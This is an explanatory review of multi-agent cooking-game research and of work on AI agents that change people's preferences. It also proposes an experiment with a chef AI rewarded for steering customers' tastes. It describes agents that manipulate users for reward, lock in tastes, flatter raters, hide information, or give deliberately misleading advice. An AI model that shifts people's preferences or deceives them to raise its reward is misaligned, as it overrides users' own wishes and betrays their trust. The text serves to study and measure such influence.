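In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) wanted practice partners that respond to the agent during play. In their kitchen, a pair can make one of three salads: lettuce and onion, tomato and carrot, or potato and broccoli. A divider separates the cooks, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side. Each cook chops an ingredient and puts it on a shared plate, and the cook on the right delivers the salad.

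All three salads earn the same reward, but each episode lasts only 40 timesteps and the cooks can't talk. If one prepares an onion and the other a carrot, they may well run out of time. A round is five episodes in a row.

The training has three levels:

- *Level 0* consists of scripted cooks, each of which always makes the same salad.
- *Level 1* agents train with the scripted cooks. They don't know in advance which salad their partner makes, so they have to find out by watching.
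- The *level 2* agent trains with level 1 agents whose networks no longer change.

The adaptive partners in training and in the main tests were all programs. They adapted by using a memory of the current round, while their networks stayed fixed, so they resemble a person who watches and goes along with a partner, but not one who gradually becomes a better cook.

Training one level at a time is meant to stop the agents from inventing private signals. When Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in the usual way, the agents always succeeded with their training partners but only 19% of the time with others. They prove that training in levels prevents such signals, but the proof assumes that each agent learns a perfect response to every partner from the level below, which the real agents did not do.

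The team trained several kinds of network with either level 0 or level 1 partners, then tested them with unfamiliar level 1 agents. One of the networks used PACE, a method Ma and colleagues had developed for discovering a partner's preferences.

| Network | Success after training with level 0 | Success after training with level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
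| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Practice with adaptive partners helped every network, which is good evidence that the type of partner matters. The table doesn't show which network is best, because each played with level 1 agents that used the same kind of network.

### Waiting, leading and testing a partner

The level 1 agents learned to wait. In 86% of episodes, they picked up an ingredient for the final salad only after the scripted cook had done so. Waiting works with a partner whose choice is already fixed, but two cooks who both wait make no progress.

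The level 2 agent learned to go first and did so in 80% of episodes, while agents trained only with scripted cooks went first in less than half. When the level 2 agent led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time.

In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two of them, and the agent didn't know which. The agent learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it while the partner reacted. The partner typically fetched an ingredient of its own after 12 timesteps if the agent's ingredient suited it, and after 29 if not. When the agent chose an unsuitable ingredient, it switched to a suitable one 61% of the time. About a fifth of the episodes in which it switched succeeded, and none did when it failed to switch.

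The agent still succeeded 77% of the time overall, because its first ingredient was suitable in 87% of episodes, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random. It probably chose well partly because it remembered the partner from earlier episodes in the round.

The researchers also tested GPT-6.1, a language model that had not practised with any of these partners and used a set of ready-made kitchen skills. It succeeded in 89% of episodes with three salads, but only 33% with six. With six salads, its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth, so it learned something about its partner, but slowly.

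The agent's reward is the same whether it helps a partner make the salad the partner wants or gets the partner to make the one the agent chose. Level 1 agents have no reward for making one salad rather than another, so they lose nothing by following the agent. A person who would rather make tomato salad may go along with the agent's onion salad to save time, and the agent still earns its full reward.

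The six-salad version is somewhat better in this respect. A partner who can't make a salad behaves much like one who refuses to, so an agent trained on this version would probably give way to a firm refusal. But it would have no reason to look for a mild preference that the person gives up as soon as the agent chooses.

### People who may have followed the agent

Twenty-five people played two rounds with the NestRL agent and two with PACE. They delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). The delivery rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE. People rated NestRL 4.4 and PACE 2.6 on a seven-point scale for adapting to them.

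Biswas and colleagues interpret the rise as the agent adapting to the person, but it could equally be the person adapting to the agent. When its partner was a program, the agent usually chose the salad and the partner followed. People who noticed that the agent went first could have followed it too, and they may have called it adaptive simply because the two no longer made different salads.

The measure the team used with programs could settle this by showing, for each episode with a person, who first picked up an ingredient for the salad they made. If the agent usually went first and people matched its choice more often by the fifth episode, people did at least some of the adapting. If people went first and the agent matched their choice more often, the paper's interpretation would be right.

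The study collected ratings after each round, but nobody played alone or with a neutral partner afterwards. Because the order of the agents varied, a crude test of whether habits carry over to a new partner is still possible. For people who played with NestRL first, the first ingredient they picked up with PACE would show whether they stuck with the salad they had made most often before.

### Shaping what a partner learns

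The last part of *From Following to Leading* describes an agent that models how its teammate learns and uses this model to lead the teammate to a better joint convention. The idea of leading an unfamiliar partner is older. For example, *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* considers an agent that tries to influence a teammate who knows less about the environment. The 119-person study tested TALENTS, which follows its partner, so the study's results are not evidence about shaping a partner.

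In an example with invented numbers, two cooks in Counter Circuit earn 60 points per game if both carry their onions round the counter, 100 if both pass them over the counter, and 40 if only one tries to pass. If the person carries, an agent that adapts will carry too, and the pair will earn 60 points in every game.

An agent that expects the person to learn might start passing anyway. Suppose she ignores the onions for three games and then joins in. The pair scores 20 points less than it would by carrying in each of those three games, and 40 more in every game after that. After five games, it has 320 points instead of 300. If the agent is wrong and she never joins in, the pair loses 20 points in every game.

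This calculation, too, includes only the team's points. The result is the same whether the person had been looking for a faster method or had enjoyed carrying onions and stopped because her partner wouldn't cooperate. A transfer test could show whether she had learned the convention or passed onions only while the agent did, but not whether she still preferred carrying them.

### A reward for influence

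*Influence-Based Team Steering* (IBTS), a method from Wei Sheng and Rohan Paleja's *Beyond Partner Diversity*, rewards agents for influence itself, which TALENTS and NestRL do not. Sheng and Paleja were concerned that agents rarely discover plans in which one cook's action helps only after another cook responds.

IBTS first builds five practice teams. At each timestep, the program identifies which of the six basic actions should change the kitchen most, judging by the positions of the cooks and objects and by who is holding what. It then predicts whether a teammate will take that action within the next four timesteps. One prediction uses only the current situation, and another also uses what the agent has just done. The agent's influence reward is

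$$r_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\big(q_{i\to j}-\omega_j,\;0\big)$$

where n is the number of cooks, ω_j is the predicted probability for teammate j from the situation alone, and q_{i→j} is the probability after taking agent i's action into account. If an agent puts down an onion and this raises its only teammate's probability from 30% to 50%, the reward is 0.2. In practice the values are usually around 0.001, and the program multiplies them by five before adding them to the game's points. There is also a small bonus for playing differently from the other practice teams.

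This rewards influence fairly literally, since it measures whether the agent made a certain response more likely, not whether the teammate wanted to respond that way. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that a large change in the kitchen isn't always useful, so the next stages of training use team scores.

They also compared it with a simpler bonus for handovers, where one cook puts something down and another soon picks it up. In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, agents averaged 48 points with the handover bonus, 105 without any bonus and 156 with the influence reward. In some runs, the agents with the handover bonus just kept exchanging items. Biswas, Palod and colleagues exclude such loops from their handover count, so this result doesn't show that every reward for handovers would fail.

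### Steering towards a better team

Next, a neural network learns to recognise the five practice teams from the last 20 timesteps of play. Each team m has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on how many points it earns. For any stretch of play h, the program computes

$$Q(h)=\sum_{m}p(m\mid h)\,S(m)$$

where p(m | h) is the probability that the play comes from team m. The final agents train with members of the practice teams, whose policies no longer change. Besides the game's points, they earn half of any rise in Q over the next ten timesteps.

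Suppose there are only two teams, with scores of 0.4 and 1. If the current play looks 80% likely to come from the weaker team and 20% likely to come from the stronger one, Q is 0.52. If the two become equally likely, Q rises to 0.70 and the agent receives a bonus of 0.09.

The agent can earn the bonus without any change in its partner. Q depends on how the whole team moves, including the agent, so the agent can raise it by playing more like a member of the better team. Because a fall in Q isn't penalized, an agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the team get worse and then improve again. The game's scoring discourages this, because the bonus is tiny compared with the points for a soup.

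"Better" here again means more points. The practice partners earn the same points as the agent, so their goals don't conflict during training. A person's goals may conflict with the agent's, and Sheng and Paleja warn that such an agent could pursue the task's reward at the expense of what users prefer.

### Results with one and two people

Sheng and Paleja tested IBTS in two-player and three-player versions of Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages and Pipeline, a kitchen where getting the onions to a pot takes a longer series of actions. In simulation, they compared it with agents that used self-play, fictitious co-play, MEP and GAMMA. They left out TALENTS because it chooses from ready-made higher-level actions, which would have given it extra knowledge of the task.

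When paired with other programs, IBTS did best in both versions of Pipeline, beating MEP by about 17%. In the two-player Asymmetric Advantages, where an onion dispenser is close to a pot, ordinary self-play scored slightly higher than IBTS (801 points to 776). The researchers also paired the agents with a language model, GPT-5-mini, which played as a partner with an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personality. IBTS averaged 187 points with these partners, and the next best agent, GAMMA, averaged 159.

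Thirty people took part in the human study. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with an agent as the third cook. Everyone played nine games, one with each of the three agents (MEP, GAMMA and IBTS) in each of three kitchens. Players weren't allowed to talk. The game moved forward only once every player had chosen an action, so the agents couldn't gain an advantage by acting faster.

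Sheng and Paleja compared IBTS with the other two agents in each of the six kitchens and found a significant lead in four of the twelve comparisons.

| Kitchen with a significant lead | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

Their version also gives points for filling a pot and taking out the soup, so a complete soup is worth 34 points. IBTS therefore leads MEP by a little over one soup per game in both kitchens. This supports the claim that IBTS can help where cooks depend on each other, but with ten people or ten pairs it's hard to tell whether it also helps elsewhere.

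After each set of three games with an agent, people rated fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. IBTS generally did well compared with the other agents, although people in the three-player games trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

One questionnaire item covered whether people often had to adjust their actions to account for their AI teammates. The paper reports only averages for broader topics, so it's unclear whether people adjusted more to IBTS. No one played without the agent afterwards.

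### One agent and two people

When two people are already coordinating, an agent can affect one of them through the other. Suppose one person passes onions to the other, who cooks them. An agent joins and starts taking the onions from the counter. The first person may continue as before, but the second has to change her strategy and find another job, even though the agent hasn't gotten in her way or passed her anything.

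Kwon, Li and colleagues argue in *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams* that models of individual people miss group patterns such as leading and following. Li, Kwon and Sadigh represent a group as a network, with a weight for each relationship between two members, and use it to plan how a robot can influence the whole team. A kitchen with one agent and two people has three such relationships. The agent belongs to only two of them, but its actions can also strengthen or weaken the one between the two people.

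The influence reward in IBTS doesn't penalize an agent for making a teammate less likely to respond. Suppose an action makes one teammate 20 percentage points more likely to respond and the other 20 points less likely. The negative effect counts as zero, so the agent receives 0.1, the same as if the other teammate were unaffected. This reward applies only while the practice teams are forming. Later, disrupting a teammate matters only if it lowers the team's points or makes the play look like that of a worse team.

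Sheng and Paleja released all 90 of the three-player games, which lets researchers look for such effects. Each pair played in the same kitchens with all three agents, so researchers could compare how often the two people passed things directly to each other with each agent. If they passed things directly less often with IBTS, the agent may have replaced some of their cooperation, even if the team scored more. Games among three people would show how much direct passing to expect without an agent.

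The two people may also want different things. If both would rather cook than fetch onions, an agent that always fetches the onions could help both. But if the agent takes over one of the pots, only one person may get to cook, and the shared score doesn't show who gave up cooking.

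## How a cooking game could test for preference change

No cooking-game study appears to have measured people's preferences both before and after they played with an agent. Zhang and colleagues asked people before play only how well they knew the video game. The waiter-chef game comes closest in design, because people who had their own role moved on to new partners, but it recorded tips and ratings rather than preferences.

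The theory is further along, mostly because of research on recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed. Micah Carroll of the Overcooked-AI team also led two papers on how such systems might change what people want.

### Why it can pay to change the customer

Suppose a cooking AI learns from its user's approval, and the user loves cake, which takes a long time and often goes wrong. The AI could become a better baker, or it could persuade the user to order toast instead, perhaps by remarking on how healthy or popular toast is. If the user ends up happy with toast, the AI will get excellent ratings without having to bake cakes.

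An invented example shows when the chef can get more reward by changing the customer's preferences. The chef has an hour, a cake takes 20 minutes and a slice of toast takes 10. The customer rates each cake 5 and each slice of toast 2, and the chef's reward is the sum of her ratings. Three cakes earn 15 and six slices of toast earn 12, so the chef makes cakes. But if ten minutes of talking would change her ratings to 3 for cake and 4 for toast, the chef could talk first, make five slices of toast in the remaining 50 minutes and earn 20.

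This assumes that each rating reflects what she likes at that moment. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what happens under other assumptions. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how she judges an outcome, including her tastes, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the kitchen, so the total depends on which θ does the judging:

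$$U_{\text{current}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t),\qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t),\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

R is the person's reward for action a in situation s, θ₀ is her state at the start, θ_t her state at timestep t, and θ_H her state at the end. The chef's hour then looks like this:

| What the chef does | Judged by current tastes | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by final tastes |
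|---|---|---|---|
| Bakes three cakes | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Talks, then makes five slices of toast | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Makes five slices of toast, then talks | 10 | 10 | 20 |

A recommender system that counts clicks uses current tastes, because people click on what they like at the time. Judging the chef by final tastes gives it even more freedom, because it can serve toast to someone who wants cake, then persuade her to prefer toast just before she fills in the survey. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot trained this way may learn to flatter its raters or hide information from them.

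An agent trained on people's initial tastes gains nothing from letting them change their minds, though this method seems safe in the table, where talking never increases the reward. If the customer tires of cake by herself and starts to order toast, each cake still earns the chef a reward of 5, so the chef benefits from talking her back into cake. The 2024 paper calls this *reward lock-in*.

Satisfying someone's initial wishes can also change the person. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. An assistant judged by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, and it would receive a perfect score even though he was miserable.

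A designer could try to remove the incentive to persuade by making the agent short-sighted. In the cake example, a chef with only 20 minutes gets less reward from persuasion, because one cake yields 5 and talking plus one slice yields 4. With 30 minutes or more, persuasion yields more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases where the person has one of two sets of tastes and can't return from the second to the first. If the second set allows a higher average reward, changing the person always yields more reward over a long enough period.

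However, some harmful influence benefits the agent immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted recommender has more reason to use it than a far-sighted one. No game length removes every incentive to influence the player.

### Simulated users whose tastes drift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested these incentives with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. At each step the recommender offered several items, the user picked one, and the user's taste could then shift. Users whose tastes lay in certain parts of the circle chose less randomly, which made it easier to keep them engaged.

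A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A recommender that looked only one step ahead had a similar but weaker effect.

The team then trained another long-term recommender whose reward also included how much people would have valued their chosen items under two other sets of tastes: their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had offered random items. The team calls changes in taste under random recommendations *natural preference shifts*. The table shows the total value of the chosen items under each of the three sets of tastes.

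| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scored highest of the three on its own measure, but the choices it led people to make had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes.

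The last row is less impressive than it looks because the team graded the recommender on the same measures it was trained on. The simulation also can't show how easily real people change, because the researchers wrote the rule by which users' tastes shift. They based it on an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that are convenient for them. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The simulation does show that an agent can find and use an opportunity to manipulate users without being told to.

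The team also trained a neural network to estimate users' tastes from their recorded choices. It ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but overrated the manipulative one, scoring it 1.28 by users' initial tastes when the correct score was −0.08. This is a good reason to measure people's preferences directly where possible, as it is in a cooking game.

### A proposed experiment

In this proposed design, a person plays a customer who orders food and an AI plays the chef who cooks it. There are two dishes, a slow one that takes 40 timesteps and a quick one that takes 10. The person can't taste the food, so the dishes have to differ in something people can enjoy on a screen, such as how they look and what happens when they arrive at the table.

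1. Everyone tries both dishes, then chooses between them ten times. There is no chef yet. A hatch delivers either dish after the same short wait, and both pay the same.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to a chef. The person places ten orders, and the pay is fixed in advance, so nobody earns more by ordering quick dishes.
3. The chef leaves, and everyone makes ten more choices at the hatch under the same conditions as before.
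4. Two weeks later, everyone returns and chooses again.

People also have to believe that the hatch is reliable. Someone who has just waited a long time for three slow dishes may order the quick one out of caution, regardless of the instructions. It would help to run a few practice deliveries before the second set of choices and to ask people how long they expect each dish to take.

The neutral chef cooks orders in the sequence they arrive and doesn't comment. The other chefs learn from a reward based on the customer's choices at the hatch. If she chose the slow dish seven times out of ten in step 1, the *initial-taste chef* earns 0.7 for each slow dish it serves and 0.3 for each quick one. The *final-taste chef*'s reward is based on her choices in step 3 instead. Both chefs lose 0.005 for every timestep of cooking, or 0.2 for a slow dish and 0.05 for a quick one.

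The final-taste chef does best when a customer ends up always choosing the quick dish, because each order is then worth 0.95. An order from a customer who always chooses the slow dish is worth only 0.80, though she is just as satisfied. The chef therefore has a reason to steer customers towards the quick dish.

The initial-taste chef earns 0.50 for a slow dish and 0.25 for a quick one when it serves the customer who chose slow dishes seven times out of ten, so it gains if she orders slow dishes every time. Its effect may not show in the group average, because the overall share of slow dishes might stay at 70% if the chef keeps slow-dish lovers on slow dishes and quick-dish lovers on quick ones. Lock-in would instead show as fewer people changing their minds than with the neutral chef.

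These chefs need practice customers whose tastes can change. If the customers' preferences stayed fixed, as they do in hidden-utility training, the final-taste chef would gain nothing by trying to steer them. But to create customers with changeable tastes, the designers have to assume how tastes change, and a chef may learn to exploit an assumption that doesn't hold for people.

Researchers could sensibly start with a scripted chef that cooks quick orders immediately and lets slow ones wait, to test whether this treatment can change people's tastes at all. They would need the trained chefs to test whether an agent learns to do this because of its reward. They could run the game online with McDonald and Gonzalez's Multi-User Gymnasium, which lets them supply their own instructions.

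### An example with 100 people per group

Suppose 100 people play with the final-taste chef and 100 with the neutral one. We count one choice per person at each stage to keep the arithmetic simple. All the numbers are invented.

| Share choosing the slow dish | Final-taste chef | Neutral chef | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| During play | 40% | 66% | 26 | 3.8 |
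| After play, delivery guaranteed | 55% | 68% | 13 | 1.9 |

The *standard error* is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. For the last row it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{100}+\frac{0.68\times0.32}{100}}\approx0.068$$

or 6.8 percentage points. Thirteen divided by 6.8 is 1.9.

The chef clearly changed what people ordered during play. A gap of 3.8 standard errors would be very unlikely by chance, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. But the change is weak evidence that people's preferences changed, because they may just have got tired of waiting.

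When both dishes were certain to arrive after the same wait, the gap fell from 26 points to 13. This suggests that about half of the effect was a change of strategy, which people dropped when they no longer needed it. The remaining 13 points are consistent with a change of preference.

These results are not quite enough to establish a lasting effect. Researchers usually require a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval here runs from just below zero to about 26 points, so the chef's effect may have disappeared entirely or lasted in full. The best single estimate is that half of it remained, but that estimate is rough. If the true gap is 13 points, a study with one choice per person would need about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

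Recording ten choices per person would reduce the standard error, but by less than recruiting ten times as many people. If two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 6.8 points to about 5.1. If each person always picks the same dish, the extra choices don't reduce it at all.

A cheaper improvement is to account for each person's choice before play. Suppose 21 of the 70 people in the final-taste group who first chose the slow dish switched to the quick one, and 6 of the other 30 switched to the slow one, leaving 55 who chose the slow dish. In the neutral group, 9 switched to the quick dish and 7 to the slow one, leaving 68. When people are compared only with others who made the same initial choice, the gap is still 13 points but is now about 2.3 standard errors. Researchers should commit to this analysis beforehand because they may be tempted to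 pick whichever version reaches statistical significance.

The experiment can show that the chef changed preferences in the group, but not that the chef changed a particular customer's taste. Even with the neutral chef, 16 out of 100 people switched. Some of them had no strong preference and might have chosen differently a minute later.

A reliable gap right after play could still reflect a habit that fades overnight. That explanation would be much weaker if the gap remained two weeks later. If the gap had disappeared by then, the chef would have changed people's tastes only briefly, if at all. People who hated waiting for the chef may be less likely to return for the retest, so researchers should report how many returned from each group and how those people had chosen earlier.

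### Did the chef teach or manipulate?

Even if a larger study confirms the 13 points, the shift in preference might be benign. Someone who has always ordered stew may try the quick dish because the chef is slow, and be glad to discover that she likes it. A person can also doubt an unfamiliar recipe and end up loving it, and an agent that never caused this kind of change would be a poor cook. The shift would be harmful if the chef had put the first diner off stew by lying about it, or by making it so frustrating that she no longer enjoyed it.

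The choices at the hatch look the same in both cases, so one way to separate them is to add a group without a chef. Each person in this group is paired with one of the final-taste chef's customers and gets the same dishes from the hatch in the same order. If this group shifts towards the quick dish as much as the chef's customers do, familiarity with the dish is probably enough to explain the change. If it doesn't, something about the chef's conduct mattered.

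A chef that can talk offers more to measure, because some of its claims will be true and others false. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures for such cases. In its experiments, a language model played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goals and can get them permanently stuck. A second model, which knew the solution, gave either helpful or deliberately misleading advice.

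Their *persuasion* score counts only the cases where the player alone would not have done what the advisor wanted:

$$\text{persuasion}=\frac{\text{cases where the advice changed the outcome as intended}}{\text{cases where the player alone had the other outcome}}$$

In the cooking example, the final-taste chef would score 21 out of 70, or 30%. The neutral chef, which wasn't trying to persuade anyone, would score 9 out of 70, or 13%. In a study with people, researchers would have to subtract this background rate, which leaves 17 percentage points.

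The *vigilance* score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how well a player tells good advice from bad. It rises when the player follows helpful advice or ignores misleading advice, and falls when the player does the opposite. A player who always follows advice, or always ignores it, doesn't earn a high score.

Unlike a puzzle, a choice between stew and toast has no correct answer, so vigilance doesn't apply directly to tastes. It does apply to factual claims, such as the chef saying that the stew pot is broken or that the quick dish will be ready first. Researchers could check whether customers act on the true claims and ignore the false ones. If tastes shift mainly among customers who believed false claims, that would be good evidence of manipulation. Researchers could also correct the false claims afterwards and repeat the choices. If a customer's new taste disappears after the correction,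 it depended on the false claim.

Being good at a game may not protect people from misleading advice. Robinson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both solved nearly all the puzzles alone, but when given misleading advice, GPT-5 scored 0.76 for vigilance and Grok 4 Fast scored −0.52. These scores come from 2025 language models and don't measure how vigilant people are, but they suggest that a cooking-game study should measure vigilance separately instead of assuming that experienced players have it.

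Researchers should also record whether the chef tries to change people's tastes, even if it fails. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots with simulated users who have unusual values, such as caring more about palindromic numbers than money. A chatbot loses points if it steers the user back towards money. Because the users are simulated, the test measures attempts to change values, not effects on real people's values. A chef might try to change people's tastes and fail, or change them without any recognisable attempt, just by being slow.

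Even perfect records of the chef's conduct don't show whether a change in the customer's preferences was good. Carroll and colleagues discuss a system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a change he would reject beforehand and approve of afterwards. They point out that the same influence can seem welcome if the story is different, even when all the numbers stay the same. In the cooking game, the slow dish could be a salty stew that the customer's doctor has warned her about. The 13 points would be the same, but most people would judge the chef differently.

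The 2024 paper proposes a cautious rule, called *unambiguous desirability*. An agent may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as if the agent had done nothing, judged by every set of tastes the person could come to have. In the cake and toast example, if she would have had her three cakes without any persuasion, being talked into toast is better by her new tastes (20 against 9) but worse by her old ones (10 against 15), so the rule forbids the persuasion.

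The rule would stop the worst chefs, but it can also block the benign case. If the customer wrongly expects to hate an unfamiliar dish, her initial judgement counts against serving it, even though she would love it. The paper acknowledges that in many settings the only policy that satisfies the rule may be to do nothing. Each of the eight objectives it compares either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use.

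### Compared with what?

A chef's effect depends on what would have happened without it. The 2024 paper defines influence by comparison with an agent that takes no action. That works for a feed, where people can read something else. But a chef that takes no action leaves every order unanswered, and ten unanswered orders might well change how someone feels about both dishes.

The neutral chef is a more useful comparison, but it can also influence players because stew still takes four times as long as the quick dish. In the invented data, the neutral group drifted from 70% to 68% after play. Researchers could add another group whose chef serves both dishes equally fast. If that group stayed at 70%, the final-taste chef and the ordinary wait together would account for 15 points, two of which the wait alone would explain. The right figure is 13 points if researchers want to know what the final-taste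 chef adds to a normal kitchen, and 15 if they want to know the effect of the whole kitchen.

A chef that ignores the orders and picks each dish by coin toss would be the closest match to the random recommender in the 2022 study. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who can see everything on offer and fully control how their own tastes develop. Nobody can collect data from such people, so the study uses random recommendations instead. Random choice is a worse baseline in the kitchen than it was in the simulation. Random items in a feed are dull but tolerable, while a customer who orders stew and gets something else half the time may be annoyed enough to change her mind about stew.

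A difference from the baseline isn't necessarily harmful, whichever baseline is used. People left alone can drift into habits they regret, and a good chef might prevent this. The 2022 study conservatively flags every shift that differs much from those it lists as safe. This makes sense for deciding which systems to examine more closely, but in an experiment it is better to report the size of the shift first and argue about its value separately.

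### What to tell people beforehand

The agents in Hong and colleagues' study steered players towards bonuses they didn't know about, but little was at stake because the game was short and played for points. An experiment designed to change what people like, with a follow-up two weeks later to see if it worked, needs a better form of consent.

Full disclosure could spoil the measurement. When Robinson and colleagues warned the players that their advisor might be trying to mislead them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall vigilance score rose from 0.03 to 0.63, while DeepSeek R1's rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. If people vary as much, a warning would make some of them much more vigilant and have little effect on others.

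A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that the chef may try to influence their choices, but not which dish it favours or which chef they have. Both groups get the same warning, so the warning alone can't create a difference between them, although it may reduce one. At the end, the researchers explain what the chef did and let people withdraw their data.

The delayed retest makes it harder to decide when to tell participants about the influence. If they learn of it straight after play, the retest measures the preferences of people who know about it. If they learn of it two weeks later, some will have spent those weeks with a deliberately induced preference, which is probably acceptable when the preference is about virtual stew. The researchers could also tell half of each group immediately and compare the halves at the retest, which would show whether knowing about the influence undoes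 it.

Before play, the researchers could also ask which kinds of influence people would accept from the chef, such as a recommendation, a deliberate delay or a false claim. These are *meta-preferences*, preferences about how one's own preferences change. Carroll and colleagues say their theory is limited because it has no explicit way to express them. Asking before play matters because a chef that can change people's taste for stew might also change how they feel about being influenced.

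### From dishes to values

A customer may have formed her taste for one animated dish over another only a few minutes earlier. Carroll and colleagues raise a related worry about their own method, which treats a preference as whatever explains someone's choice at that moment and so doesn't capture what the person wants in the long term. If a chef shifts such a taste by 13 points, that doesn't show that it could change the customer's politics or religion, or even what she cooks at home.

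A null result would be only slightly more informative. A chef that can't change a weak taste in ten orders is unlikely to change a strong one in the same number. But a system that talks to someone every day for a year has far more opportunity to change their preferences, and theory predicts that influence becomes worthwhile with longer exposure.

Measuring how much people care would bring the design closer to testing values. After the choices with equal pay, the researchers could ask how many points each person would give up to get her favourite dish. If the 13-point shift comes entirely from people who wouldn't give up any points, the chef has mostly moved those who were nearly indifferent. It would be more worrying if people who would give up many points shifted just as far. Letting people eat their chosen dish at the end would also make the choice more serious, but would require a real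 kitchen.

People often express their values as rules they set for themselves, and a game can include such rules. The 2024 paper describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. In the cooking game, customers could choose before play whether to set a rule, such as eating only slow dishes, and the chef would remind them of it whenever they ordered something else. Researchers could then compare how many people drop their rule with each chef, and how many choose the same rule again two weeks later.
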